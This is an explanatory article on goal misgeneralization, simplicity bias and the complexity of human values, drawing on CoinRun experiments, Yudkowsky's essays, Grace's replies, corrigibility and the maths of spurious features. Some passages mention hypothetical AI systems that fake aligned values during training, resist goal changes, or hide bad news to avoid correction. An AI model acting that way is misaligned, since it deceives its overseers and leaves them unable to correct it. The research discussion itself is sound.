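# Are intended goals harder to learn than proxies? Complexity of value and the simplicity bias of training

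## What are an intended goal, a proxy and a simplicity bias?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers want. This is difficult partly because training rarely singles out one goal. Designers train a system on a finite set of cases, and several goals may call for the same behaviour in all of them. The *intended goal* is what the designers want the system to pursue, in training and outside it. A *proxy* is another goal or feature that agrees with the intended goal on most or all of the training data. A system that has learned the proxy appears to work until it meets a case where the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour. One argument holds that systems will usually learn the proxy, because human values are complicated and neural networks learn simple things more readily.

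A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training usually uses gradient descent, an algorithm that computes a *loss*, a single number for how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of training cases. The algorithm works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats these steps, often millions of times, and none of them involves specifying a goal for the network.

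Language models go through the loop in stages. In *pretraining*, the network learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text, and in doing so learns a lot about how the world works, including people and what they value. This knowledge is its *world model*. Later training adjusts the same parameters so that the system follows instructions or completes tasks. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the system acts and receives a numerical reward, and the algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely.

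### CoinRun

The standard small example of a learned proxy comes from the video game CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent (a network that chooses actions) to play the game. The agent saw only the pixels on the screen, and it received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. It trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, and in every level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

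The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable spots. The agent still handled the enemies and obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned something like "go right", which had earned the same reward during training as "get the coin".

"Something like" is deliberate, since "go right" and "go to the wall" also coincide in training. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it ran through and kept going right. The system also had a *critic*, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. One training run had therefore produced two proxies in the same system, "go right" in the agent's behavior and "go to the wall" in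 the critic's estimates.

What helped was a small change in the training levels. When the coin lay in a random place in just 2% of them, agents missed it far less often at test time, and larger shares helped more. Such a level is a *disambiguating example*, a training case in which the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour. (Even with no such levels, agents missed the coin a little less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so the coin had left some trace.)

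The 2% figure varies between environments. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three similar maze games and varied the share of disambiguating levels. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. In that game and another about keys and chests, ordinary training kept producing agents that followed the proxy until the share reached about 10%. In the third game, about 1% was enough to prevent this.

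They also proved a simple result about why rare examples may fail to help. It assumes that rewards are scaled so that no level gives a reward above 1, and that training stops at some policy (a rule for choosing actions) whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable. If disambiguating levels make up a share $\alpha$ of the training set, a policy that pursues the proxy on every level loses at most $\alpha$ in average reward. So whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can stop at that policy, though the proof doesn't establish whether it will.

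In *goal misgeneralization*, which is what happened in CoinRun, a system stays capable in new situations but pursues a proxy instead of the intended goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish this from a loss of capability. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could do so by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot and collected repeated penalties. "Goal" here describes behaviour, and Shah and colleagues' definition does not require the network to contain a representation of a goal, let alone a desire.

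Goal misgeneralization also differs from writing down the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates this with CoinRun, where the designers rewarded the agent if and only if it took the coin, so they had specified exactly what they wanted.

Langosco and colleagues suggest two general reasons why a proxy such as "go right" may be easier to learn than an intended goal such as "get the coin". The proxy may rely on simpler features, or it may be *denser*, meaning that the agent makes progress on it more often. Their CoinRun experiment does not separate the two reasons, so it shows an agent learning a proxy instead of the intended goal but is only weak evidence that simplicity was the cause.

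### Two things "simplicity bias" can mean

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of trained networks to fit data with simple functions, and to learn simple patterns before complex ones. This definition combines two claims, one about the result of training and one about the order of learning.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied which functions networks end up with after training, in a case small enough to count. Their networks learned rules that take seven bits and return one, training on 64 of the 128 possible inputs. That leaves $2^{64}$ ways to label the other half, about $2\times10^{19}$, all consistent with the training data. A learner that picked among these at random would do no better than chance on the unseen inputs. Networks with a standard set-up did much better than chance when the true rule was simple and poorly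 when it was very complex, and the function they learned most often was typically simpler than the true one.

Much of this bias is present before training starts. Mingard and colleagues drew a network's parameters at random and asked how likely it was to compute a given function $f$. The probability falls off exponentially with the function's complexity $K(f)$:

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. Simple functions take up far more of the space that gradient descent searches.

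Simplicity bias can be so strong that a network ignores every predictive feature except the simplest. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on data in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling the simplest feature dropped performance to about chance, while scrambling all the complex ones left it perfect.

Other evidence comes from the order in which networks learn. *Position* (2026), which argues that a science of AI must study how networks change during training, cites findings that they first learn how the averages of each class differ, then how pairs of inputs vary together, and later more complex statistics. Very early in training, a language model's predictions reflect little more than how common each word is. *Position* also questions whether the bias is for simplicity itself. Perhaps networks just learn frequent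 patterns first, and the patterns that occur often in nature happen to be simple.

Researchers often treat the two claims as one, though Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, call the early learning of smooth, slowly varying patterns a "related but different effect". In practice, one can hold without the other. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) mentions image networks that learn colour first but end up relying on shape. The distinction matters for alignment because a proxy that a network learns early and later stops relying on is a much smaller problem than one it keeps using.

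Both tendencies depend on how a network is designed or trained. *Neural Redshift*, by Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, attributes the bias towards simple functions to particular design choices, including the common ReLU activation (a function that turns negative values into zero), and finds that other designs lack it. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), ordinary gradient descent in a simple linear network learns the components of a solution one at a time, strongest first, whereas an idealized version of the newer Muon algorithm learns them all at the same speed.

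### Degree and description length

All this assumes a measure of simplicity, but there is no agreed measure. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) goes through about half a dozen definitions from the literature and expects them to correlate strongly except on specially constructed functions. The debate about goals relies mostly on two of them.

The *degree* of a function is the largest number of input variables multiplied together in any one of its terms. Take three bits, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, each either $+1$ or $-1$. The rule "output $x_1$" has degree 1. The rule "output $x_1x_2x_3$" has degree 3. It returns $+1$ when an even number of the bits are $-1$, and computer scientists call it a *parity*. Someone who knows only two of the three bits can still only guess the output, so a network that has learned to use only some of the bits is no more accurate than one that uses none. In Paren's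 experiments, parities over longer strings of bits were harder for networks to learn.

Functions of the same degree can differ in how hard they are to learn. The function $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ also has degree 3, but $x_1$ alone gives the right sign for six of the eight possible inputs, so a network can learn $x_1$ first and improve from there. *Complexity Matters* (2024) calls such functions *staircases* and notes that the computation needed to learn them grows polynomially with degree, while for parities it grows exponentially.

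The *description length* of something, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Suppose a program has to print a million digits. If the digits alternate between 0 and 1, one line of code can print "01" 500,000 times. If they record a million coin tosses, almost certainly no program is much shorter than one that contains the whole sequence, so the description length is about a million bits. No algorithm can compute description length exactly in general, so researchers estimate it with compression methods, as Mingard and colleagues did.

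For CoinRun, "keep going right and jump over things" looks like a short program. "Go to the coin" looks longer, at least when written in terms of raw pixels, because the program has to include a rule for which arrangements of pixels count as a coin. Program length and degree can disagree, however. For example, the parity of a thousand bits has degree 1,000, but a one-line program can compute it.

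Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn description length into a prediction about when a network will drop a proxy. They treat training as a search for the rule $p$ with the lowest total cost,

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the description length of the rule, $N$ the number of training examples and $D(p)$ the average number of extra bits per example that the rule's errors cost. Say a proxy is 1,000 bits shorter than the intended rule but costs 0.1 extra bits per example. The proxy is cheaper up to 10,000 examples and the intended rule is cheaper after that. If the proxy never errs on the training data, as in CoinRun with the coin always at the end, $D$ is zero for both rules and no amount of further data of the same kind closes the gap.

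Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. The shape of the digit determined the label, its colour was a shortcut, and a watermark on every image gave a further clue that was more complex to use. The amount of data at which networks switched from one feature to another matched the prediction closely, with a correlation of 0.976. However, they estimated $L$ by counting a rule as short if a network learned it from few examples. The result is good evidence that networks trade ease of learning against accuracy, but it cannot show that a rule with a long description *in the program sense* is slow to learn, because the measurement assumes that link.

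### The argument and the reply

With these terms the argument fits in four lines:

1. Human values have a long description; no short program captures what people care about.
2. Training favours simple functions, and learns simple patterns first.
3. For most goals that designers would want a system to have, there are proxies that fit the training data about as well and are simpler.
4. So training learns a proxy first, and the intended goal late or never.

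"Late" applies when the training data contain disambiguating examples, because the proxy then still makes errors that gradient descent can correct. "Never" applies when the data contain no such examples, or too few to matter. The inference from premises 1 and 2 to the conclusion is the step most open to question. Premise 1 is about description length, while premise 2 rests on experiments that measure simplicity in several other ways, so the conclusion follows only if the goal with the shorter description is also simpler by those measures. It also depends on both halves of premise 2, that the proxy is learned early and that it persists to the end of training.

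The main reply is that the length of a goal's description depends on the language used. A goal that takes a very long description in terms of raw pixels or text may take only a short one for a network whose world model already contains the concepts to express it.

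## In what sense are human values complex?

The claim that human values have a long description comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. He means that the shortest possible description of them is long. According to MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), what people want would have high Kolmogorov complexity even if they had thought their judgements through and made them consistent.

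In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky grants that a brain is not infinitely complicated, so some finite message describes every judgement its owner would make. He holds that this message is long and that no single principle, such as happiness or reproductive fitness, generates it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the stronger claim that in practical situations no algorithm could calculate the value of the options precisely and objectively, because someone who had scored every option on every criterion would still have to decide how much each criterion counts. Yudkowsky's thesis doesn't depend on this claim. People do weigh criteria somehow, so if brains are physical systems, they do so by some procedure, however long it is.

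### The burning building

In Yudkowsky's best-known example, someone in a wheelchair outside a burning building wishes to save their elderly mother, who is trapped inside. They have a device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a time machine that resets time repeatedly until a suitable outcome occurs. The device does not understand English, so the user has to enter a function that assigns each outcome a reset probability. Outcomes with a lower reset probability become more likely.

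The user holds up a photo so the pump can identify the mother, then enters a function that lowers the reset probability as she gets farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. She is now far from the centre of the building, but the function did not include whether she was alive.

Suppose the user adds a rule against explosions. The mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. A rule that she must survive would still permit terrible burns, and a rule against injury would permit a rescue so frightening that it traumatizes her. The user would accept the death of the family dog if that were necessary to save her, but would prefer to avoid it. Each correction reveals something else the user cares about, and Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

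The growing list of corrections doesn't by itself show that values have a long description. A table of sums never ends, but a short rule for addition generates all of it (Yudkowsky makes this comparison himself). Similarly, the user didn't hold "don't blow up the building" as a separate value, and would have worked it out from wanting the mother to live. The complexity of values depends on the length of whatever generates the verdicts. The example is evidence about that length only through the number of separate concerns it reveals: life, health, peace of mind, animals, other people.

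The disaster also depends on how hard the pump pushes. If an outcome $o$ would ordinarily have probability $P(o)$, and the user gives it reset probability $r(o)$, its chance of being the final outcome is proportional to

$$P(o)\,\bigl(1-r(o)\bigr)$$

Suppose a firefighter ordinarily has a 1 in 100 chance of carrying the mother out, and an explosion has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of throwing her out. If the reset probability is 99% for the firefighter and zero for the explosion, the pump raises the odds of the explosion relative to the firefighter by a factor of 100, but the firefighter is still 100 times likelier. The explosion becomes the likelier outcome only if that factor exceeds 10,000. A crude wish is therefore much less dangerous when a weak *optimizer* (a system that searches for outcomes that score highly) grants it than when a strong one does.

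### One principle or many?

Better evidence for a long description is that attempts to reduce values to one principle keep failing. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. Some of these look like means to others. More freedom often makes people happier, for instance. But people must care about something besides happiness, because a powerful agent that cared only about happiness would have better options than freedom, such as making many brains and setting them to maximum happiness, and most people would not want that future.

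Arbital adds a counting argument that most long strings have no short description. There are $2^{8000}$ strings of 1,000 bytes, but fewer than $2^{7921}$ programs of 990 bytes or less, so fewer than one string in $2^{79}$ can be shortened by ten bytes or more. The argument is correct, but it applies to strings picked at random, and human values came from evolution, upbringing and culture. A process with a short description can produce output that looks patternless, such as the digits of π.

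Arbital acknowledges that a very small program might in principle pick out human values by simulating evolution repeatedly until a species similar to humanity appeared. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so human values would then be simple by that measure. Arbital excludes such programs because nobody could run them. The thesis is therefore about descriptions that developers could actually use, which makes it weaker than a claim about Kolmogorov complexity, and more relevant.

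Arbital also contrasts values with factual reasoning, which does seem to have a short core: prefer hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. Natural selection shaped human brains to find fruit and avoid snakes, and the same brains later worked out general relativity. If values have no such core, a system that makes good moral choices in several kinds of situation may still fail in the next kind, while its factual reasoning carries over. However, such a failure doesn't require complex values, since the CoinRun agent failed in the same way and its intended goal, getting the coin, is simple.

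Goodness often seems obvious, even if human values are this complicated. *Underestimating complexity of value because goodness feels like a simple property* (Yudkowsky, 2016) suggests that this is because the brain does a complicated calculation and we are aware only of the result, a relatively simple quantity. People then expect an AI to learn the difference between good and bad kinds of happiness from a few examples.

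### Boredom and fragility

The first thesis is often paired with a second, the *fragility* thesis, according to which a goal that leaves out just one component of human values can lose nearly all of the value. MIRI compares this to dialling nine of ten digits of a phone number correctly, which does not reach somebody 90% similar to the person you wanted.

Fragility and complexity are independent. A phone number is fragile but has a short description, about 33 bits. A shopping list of a thousand items has a long description, but forgetting one item does very little harm.

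The standard example of a missing component is boredom. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a mind with almost all human values except the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. He also describes a mind that wants the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend but doesn't care whether it has done so, and one that makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience of them. He claims that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would be.

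Boredom is itself a complex value. *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) points out that people don't want to get bored with breathing, even though they repeat the same motions for decades. So "avoid repetition" would be a poor substitute for human boredom.

Whether an omission is fatal depends on how the components combine. If total value is a sum,

$$V = v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_n$$

then losing one component costs only that component. If it is a product,

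$$V = v_1 \times v_2 \times \dots \times v_n$$

then losing any one of them leaves nothing. Yudkowsky's examples make a product plausible in some cases, since a universe full of discoveries with nobody there to experience them does seem close to worthless. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* draws attention to the same assumption from the other direction. If values add up, and only some of them keep growing as resources grow, then those few would dominate in a very large future, and complex values could lead to a fairly simple outcome. This fails if the values that don't grow multiply the ones that do.

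In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues that examples such as boredom concern the wrong kind of error. She notes that one could call human faces fragile too, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but networks that learn from photographs of faces almost never do. Similarly, people might leave out boredom when they write down human values from memory, but a system that learned values from a lot of data might get every component slightly wrong and omit none.

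Grace also argues that human values are a region rather than a single point. People would probably still disagree after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. An AI whose values fell inside this region would be no worse, on average, than having some other human in charge. The question is then how far the learned values would be from the true ones, and how far they could safely be. More training data should reduce this distance. Grace makes an exception for a system that understands it is in training and pretends to have the right values, since its real values could be almost anything.

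Yudkowsky's proposal already included learning before Grace wrote. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), a short version of his paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, recommends learning human values in detail rather than using a simple design. The disagreement is over whether the learned values would be close enough to human values.

There are good reasons to doubt that success at generating faces shows that an AI can learn human values. A face generator produces typical faces, whereas an AI that pursues a goal looks for the outcomes that score highest. The image that a network rates as most face-like may not look like a face. People are also much worse at judging whether a plan would lead to a good future than at spotting a bad face, so training examples for values may contain mistakes that nobody notices.

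Small errors can also compound if the components of value multiply. With ten components, each at 95% of its proper level, the product is about 60% of the full value. With a hundred components, it is less than 1%. If the components were added instead, the total would be 95% in both cases. Grace's conclusion therefore depends on how values combine, as Yudkowsky's does.

More importantly for learned goals, training can make the kind of error that Grace thinks it would avoid. The CoinRun agent, for instance, left out the coin almost entirely instead of learning a slightly inaccurate idea of it. Yudkowsky has a similar worry about smiles. *Magical Categories* (2008) discusses a plan by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to build machines that learn to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then to use what they learn as the values of more intelligent machines. In Edge's *What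 Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky describes how such a plan could fail. The AI seems to succeed while it is making people smile, but once it is able to, it fills the universe with microscopic smiley faces. More examples of smiling, happy people would not help without examples that distinguish happiness from smiling, such as people who smile while they are miserable.

So fragility depends on human values themselves and also on how accurate the alignment method is, how strongly the system optimizes, and whether people can still correct it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) formally derives conditions, on both the true values and the method's accuracy, under which the method can let through an agent with catastrophic values. In *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019), Grace argues that if AI systems gain influence gradually, what matters is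 whether people can correct the systems' values faster than that influence grows. There may be no time to correct a system's values if it takes over suddenly.

### Must human values fit in the genome?

None of these arguments quantifies the complexity of human values, but DNA gives a rough upper limit for the innate part. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possible letters and so takes two bits to store, which means the whole sequence fits in about 775 megabytes. Comparisons between species suggest that natural selection has preserved only about a tenth of it. That leaves less than 100 megabytes for instructions that build the whole body, and the part that shapes what people care about must be smaller.

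The obvious reply is that people aren't born with their adult values. Genes may supply some simple likes and dislikes and a capacity to learn, and the rest comes from parents, friends, language and a particular culture. A description of an adult's values would then have to include the relevant parts of that experience. The genome also needs a cell to express it, and getting from DNA to an adult's judgements takes an enormous amount of computation, so having the genome would bring a developer no closer to knowing what anyone wants.

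Experience has a limit too. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that an adult retains around a billion bits, or about 125 megabytes, from a lifetime of learning. His estimate concerns memory and may miss habits and tastes that people pick up without remembering anything in particular. It also describes one person, and different people learn different things. Still, if genes and memory together come to something like a gigabyte at most, a description of human values is far too long to write by hand but short enough for a neural network to store. A language model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes.

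These limits make it hard to argue that human values are too complex for a network to represent, but they do not show that training would find those values.

### The pattern in evaluative words

Moral philosophers debate the same question in terms of language. *Particularists* hold that no set of principles captures which actions are right, because the same feature can count for an action in one case and against it in another. For example, pleasure usually makes an activity better, but a torturer's pleasure makes torture worse. One might conclude that right actions have nothing in common that can be described without moral words. If so, a description of human values would have to be an enormous list of cases.

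Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reject this in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). People learn words such as "right", "fair" and "cruel" from a finite number of cases, then apply them to new cases, and other speakers understand them and often agree. If the cases had no pattern in common, the old ones couldn't guide anyone in judging new ones. So there must be a pattern, even if nobody can state it.

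This fits the complexity thesis, because a pattern can be complicated, but it rules out the most extreme version, on which values are an endless list. It also suggests a crude limit on how much of the pattern a person could have learned from examples alone. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, so somebody who heard 100 verdicts a day for 20 years would receive at most 730,000 bits, or about 91 kilobytes. The rest would have to come from other sources, such as explanations, stories, or dispositions that people already share.

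Those shared dispositions are a weak point when the argument moves from people to machines. A child who hears that it was cruel to tease a classmate already has some idea of how it feels to be hurt, and probably generalizes in roughly the same way as the adults who taught it. The pattern may be easy to find only for a learner with a human psychology. A neural network has its own simplicity bias, and the same examples may lead it to a different pattern that also fits all of them. Arbital makes the point in terms of description length: if values take 1,000 bytes to specify, the labelled examples may leave 50 of those bytes undetermined. (What language models' fluent use of such words shows is a dispute of its own.)

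### How much must an intended goal contain?

So far "human values" has meant everything that people care about, but a designer might want much less than that. Arbital's thesis is compatible with this, because it covers only goals that contain the values themselves, not goals that refer to them indirectly, such as "find out what people want and do that". An indirect goal can be shorter than one that spells out the values, but how much shorter depends on what the system already knows.

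The most demanding target is *all human values*. This target makes sense for an AI that would act on its own judgement, with great power and no further supervision. If the fragility thesis is right, such an AI would need to learn nearly all of them. But no current system has to work without supervision, and the arguments for complexity are weaker for an AI that people can switch off.

A more modest target is *following instructions as the speaker means them*. The system wouldn't have to contain a theory of the good life, because a person would supply the aim each time. The same goal, "do what this person means", would serve for every request and for people with very different values. But such a system still needs access to a great deal of the speaker's values. In the burning building example, the instruction "Get my mother out" is short only because the listener already knows what the speaker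 would hate to see happen. Another example, from a comment on the Arbital page, is getting an AI to paint all the cars pink without also filling galaxies with pink cars. The system might hold the speaker's values as facts about the speaker rather than as its own goals, so the goal could be short even if the knowledge is not.

Another candidate is accepting correction, which alignment researchers call *corrigibility*. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, argues in the essay series *CAST: Corrigibility As Singular Target* (2024) that developers should make this an AI's only goal. A corrigible system, in his sense, treats itself as a possibly flawed tool and tries to keep its overseers able to find and fix its flaws. He considers this much simpler than human values. The goal doesn't involve beauty, friendship or boredom, and it would be much the same whatever the AI's overseers cared about. It may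 also be less fragile, because a system that is only roughly corrigible would help people notice and remove the remaining error. With most other goals, a system has a reason to resist changes to its goal.

It is hard to define correction without relying on human values again. The Outcome Pump had an Emergency Regret Button, and it strongly avoided outcomes in which the user pressed the button. This was meant to prevent results the user would regret, but a burning beam killed the user as they reached for the button, so nobody pressed it. A rule that the system must never block the button would exclude the beam but would still allow the system to hide bad news so that nobody wanted to press the button. A rule against manipulation would exclude that too, but the system would then need to tell manipulation from honest advice, and people make that distinction partly by their values. Harms offers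 a formal measure of corrigibility but calls it "faux" in the essay's title. His claim that corrigibility is simple therefore rests on an intuition that its many requirements have one source, which nobody has yet written down as a short program.

The least demanding target is *avoiding catastrophe*. Nearly everyone agrees that human extinction would be terrible, including people who disagree about almost everything else. A rough boundary between catastrophic actions and the rest might be enough, because most everyday actions are far from it. According to a comment on the Arbital page, a simple and robust way to tell good outcomes from catastrophic ones, at least for simple tasks, would remove the whole family of value-identification problems.

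But an AI that did nothing would satisfy this target, so the target has to be combined with another goal. If the system pursues that other goal strongly, a list of forbidden catastrophes has the same weakness as the list of corrections to the burning-building wish, because it excludes only the disasters somebody thought of. A general definition of catastrophe would have to cover futures in which everyone survives but has lost their freedom or the ability to change course. The more of these futures it covers, the closer it gets to a description of what people value.

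Avoiding catastrophe also poses a practical problem for training, however short the goal's description is. Designers can't train a system on real catastrophes, and simulated ones may be easy to tell from real ones. Training cases that separate "avoid catastrophe" from "avoid what my overseers would notice and punish" will therefore be rare.

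## How does an easy feature delay the learning of a harder one?

Games such as CoinRun are too complicated for anyone to calculate why training produced the proxy. In *Complexity Matters*, GuanWen Qiu, Da Kuang and Surbhi Goel use strings of bits instead, which lets them set exactly how complex the proxy is and how often it agrees with the right answer, and derive part of the result by hand.

### The data, the network and the measurements

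Each example is a string of $n$ bits, each $+1$ or $-1$. The core feature $f_c$ is a function of $c$ of these bits and gives the label. The spurious feature $f_s$ is a function of $s$ other bits, and the remaining bits are noise. With probability $\lambda$, an example is a random string on which $f_c$ and $f_s$ agree. The other examples, a share $1-\lambda$ of the data, are random strings on which they disagree, and these are called disambiguating examples. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the spurious feature gives no information about the label, and at $\lambda = 0.9$ a network that used only the spurious feature would be right 90% of the time.

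The researchers ran experiments with two parities and two staircases. Knowing only some of the bits helps predict the label for a staircase but not for a parity. A staircase's label is the sign of its sum, and the first bit alone gives the right sign for about 66% of strings when the staircase has degree 7 and about 60% when it has degree 14.

The network has two layers. Each of the 100 *neurons* in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the bits, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it isn't. The second layer computes a weighted sum of these outputs, and the sign of that sum is the prediction. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small random batches, here of 64 examples. In the main experiments every batch contained new examples, so a shortage of data could not explain any delay.

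Accuracy on the training data doesn't reliably show which feature a network uses, so the main measure is the *core correlation*, the average of $f_c(x)$ times the prediction over uniformly random strings. It is 1 for a network that is always right and 0 for one that guesses at random. A network that follows only the spurious feature also scores 0, because the two features agree on half of all strings.

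The researchers also measured a *decoded* core correlation. They froze the first layer and fitted a new last layer to the core feature, using up to 2,000 strings on which the two features agreed half the time. If the decoded correlation is high while the ordinary one is low, the first layer has already learned the core feature but the original last layer makes little use of it. Fitting the new last layer to the spurious feature $f_s$ measures how much of that feature remains in the first layer.

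### Why the simpler parity comes first

Suppose both features are parities, and the network starts by outputting zero for every string. The gradient of the weight from one core bit, $x_j$, to one neuron is proportional to the average of $y x_j$ over the strings that activate the neuron, where $y$ is the label. The label is the product of all $c$ core bits, and $x_j^2 = 1$, so $y x_j$ is the parity of the other $c-1$ core bits. The gradient is large only if the strings that activate the neuron tend to have the same parity on those bits.

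A neuron that starts with equal weights on all $n$ bits switches on when more than half of them are $+1$. Whether it is on correlates weakly with any single bit, more weakly with the product of three bits, and more weakly still with the product of five. For long strings, the correlation falls by a factor of about $n$ for every two bits added to the product.

The calculation for a spurious bit is the same, except that the product has $s-1$ bits and the spurious parity matches the label only some of the time, which contributes a factor of $2\lambda-1$. Dividing one gradient by the other gives

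$$\frac{\text{gradient on a spurious bit}}{\text{gradient on a core bit}} \approx (2\lambda-1)\,n^{(c-s)/2}$$

up to constants that depend on $c$ and $s$.

These constants matter a lot for short strings. With 21 bits, $c=10$ and $s=4$, the term $n^{(c-s)/2}$ is about 9,000, but the exact correlations differ by a factor of only about 32. At $\lambda=0.9$, the spurious gradient is then about 25 times as large as the core one. The formula describes how the gap grows with string length better than it estimates the gap's size.

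At this stage the network learns the spurious feature sooner, but this doesn't yet slow the learning of the core feature. The core feature's contribution to the gradient does not depend on $\lambda$.

### Where the slowdown comes from

The delay starts once the network has fitted the spurious feature. It follows from cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. Under this loss, each example changes the parameters in proportion to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label, which can be thought of as the example's remaining error. An untrained network gives each label a probability of 1/2, so the remaining error is 1/2 on every example.

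Now suppose one part of the network has fitted the spurious feature as well as it can, while the rest still outputs about zero. The best that the fitted part can do is to give probability $\lambda$ to the label that $f_s$ indicates. On the examples where the features agree, a share $\lambda$ of the data, the remaining error is $1-\lambda$. On the examples where they disagree, a share $1-\lambda$, it is $\lambda$. The average is

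$$\lambda(1-\lambda)+(1-\lambda)\lambda = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

The two groups of examples contribute equally to this sum, although one group may be much larger. The spurious feature therefore can't reduce the error any further, and the core feature is all that is left to learn. But the gradient that teaches it is smaller than it would be if there were no spurious correlation, by a factor of

$$\frac{2\lambda(1-\lambda)}{1/2} = 4\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

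The last column of the table assumes that learning time is inversely proportional to the gradient, which is only a rough guide.

| $\lambda$ | Disambiguating examples | Core gradient, compared with no spurious correlation | Implied learning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 1× |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.64 | 1.6× |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.36 | 2.8× |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.04 | 25× |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.004 | 250× |
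| 1 | none | 0 | no limit |

When disambiguating examples are rare, halving their share roughly doubles the delay. The formula does not include the degree of the spurious feature, but a simpler proxy still causes a longer delay. The network fits it earlier, so the core feature grows under the reduced gradient for more of training.

This derivation assumes that the network fits the spurious feature completely before the core feature starts to grow. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a result without that assumption for a very small case, in which the core feature is the parity of two bits and the spurious feature is a single bit. Both layers train together with ordinary SGD. Early in training, a neuron's output weight and its weight on the spurious bit come to have the same sign. Each then makes the other grow, so the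 spurious feature grows exponentially. After that, the network is confident on most examples, and the core feature hardly grows.

Their theorem describes the network after roughly as much training as it would need to learn the two-bit parity alone. As the strings get longer, its accuracy approaches 100% where the features agree and 0% where they disagree. The theorem requires the share of disambiguating examples to shrink towards zero as well. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the parity if that share stays constant.

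### Late or never

For any $\lambda$ below 1, the formula leaves some gradient for the core feature. A network with unlimited new data and enough spare neurons should therefore learn it eventually, though a simpler proxy delays this. In *Complexity Matters*, the network eventually fitted the core function perfectly even at $\lambda=0.99$.

At $\lambda=1$, no examples distinguish the core feature from the spurious one, as in CoinRun when the coin is always at the end of the level. The core gradient doesn't vanish immediately, because the network takes time to become confident in the spurious feature, and it may learn part of the core feature in the meantime. But no example penalizes the network for relying on the proxy.

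When $\lambda$ is below 1, a network may never learn the harder feature. One reason is that when data is limited, a network that trains on a fixed set of strings can memorize the exceptions to the proxy instead of learning the rule behind them. At $\lambda=0.99$, a set of 20,000 strings contains only about 200 exceptions. Qiu and colleagues trained networks on fixed sets of 20,000 to 60,000 strings and found that slower learning of the core feature went with worse final performance. With 20,000 strings, the outcome of the parity runs depended heavily on the random starting parameters, and many runs ended with a low core correlation, plausibly because the networks memorized the exceptions.

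Network size matters because neurons that have learned the spurious feature are hard to reuse. Once a neuron's weights on the spurious bits are large enough, those bits determine whether it is on, regardless of the core bits. The gradient on its core weights then averages to zero, and those weights stop changing. A wide network has other neurons that can learn the core feature, but in a small one, the spurious feature may take up so many neurons that the network never learns the core feature.

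Developers may also stop training too early. At $\lambda=0.999$, a network that uses only the proxy is right 99.9% of the time, so its developers may well think it is finished long before it learns the core feature.

### What happened in the experiments

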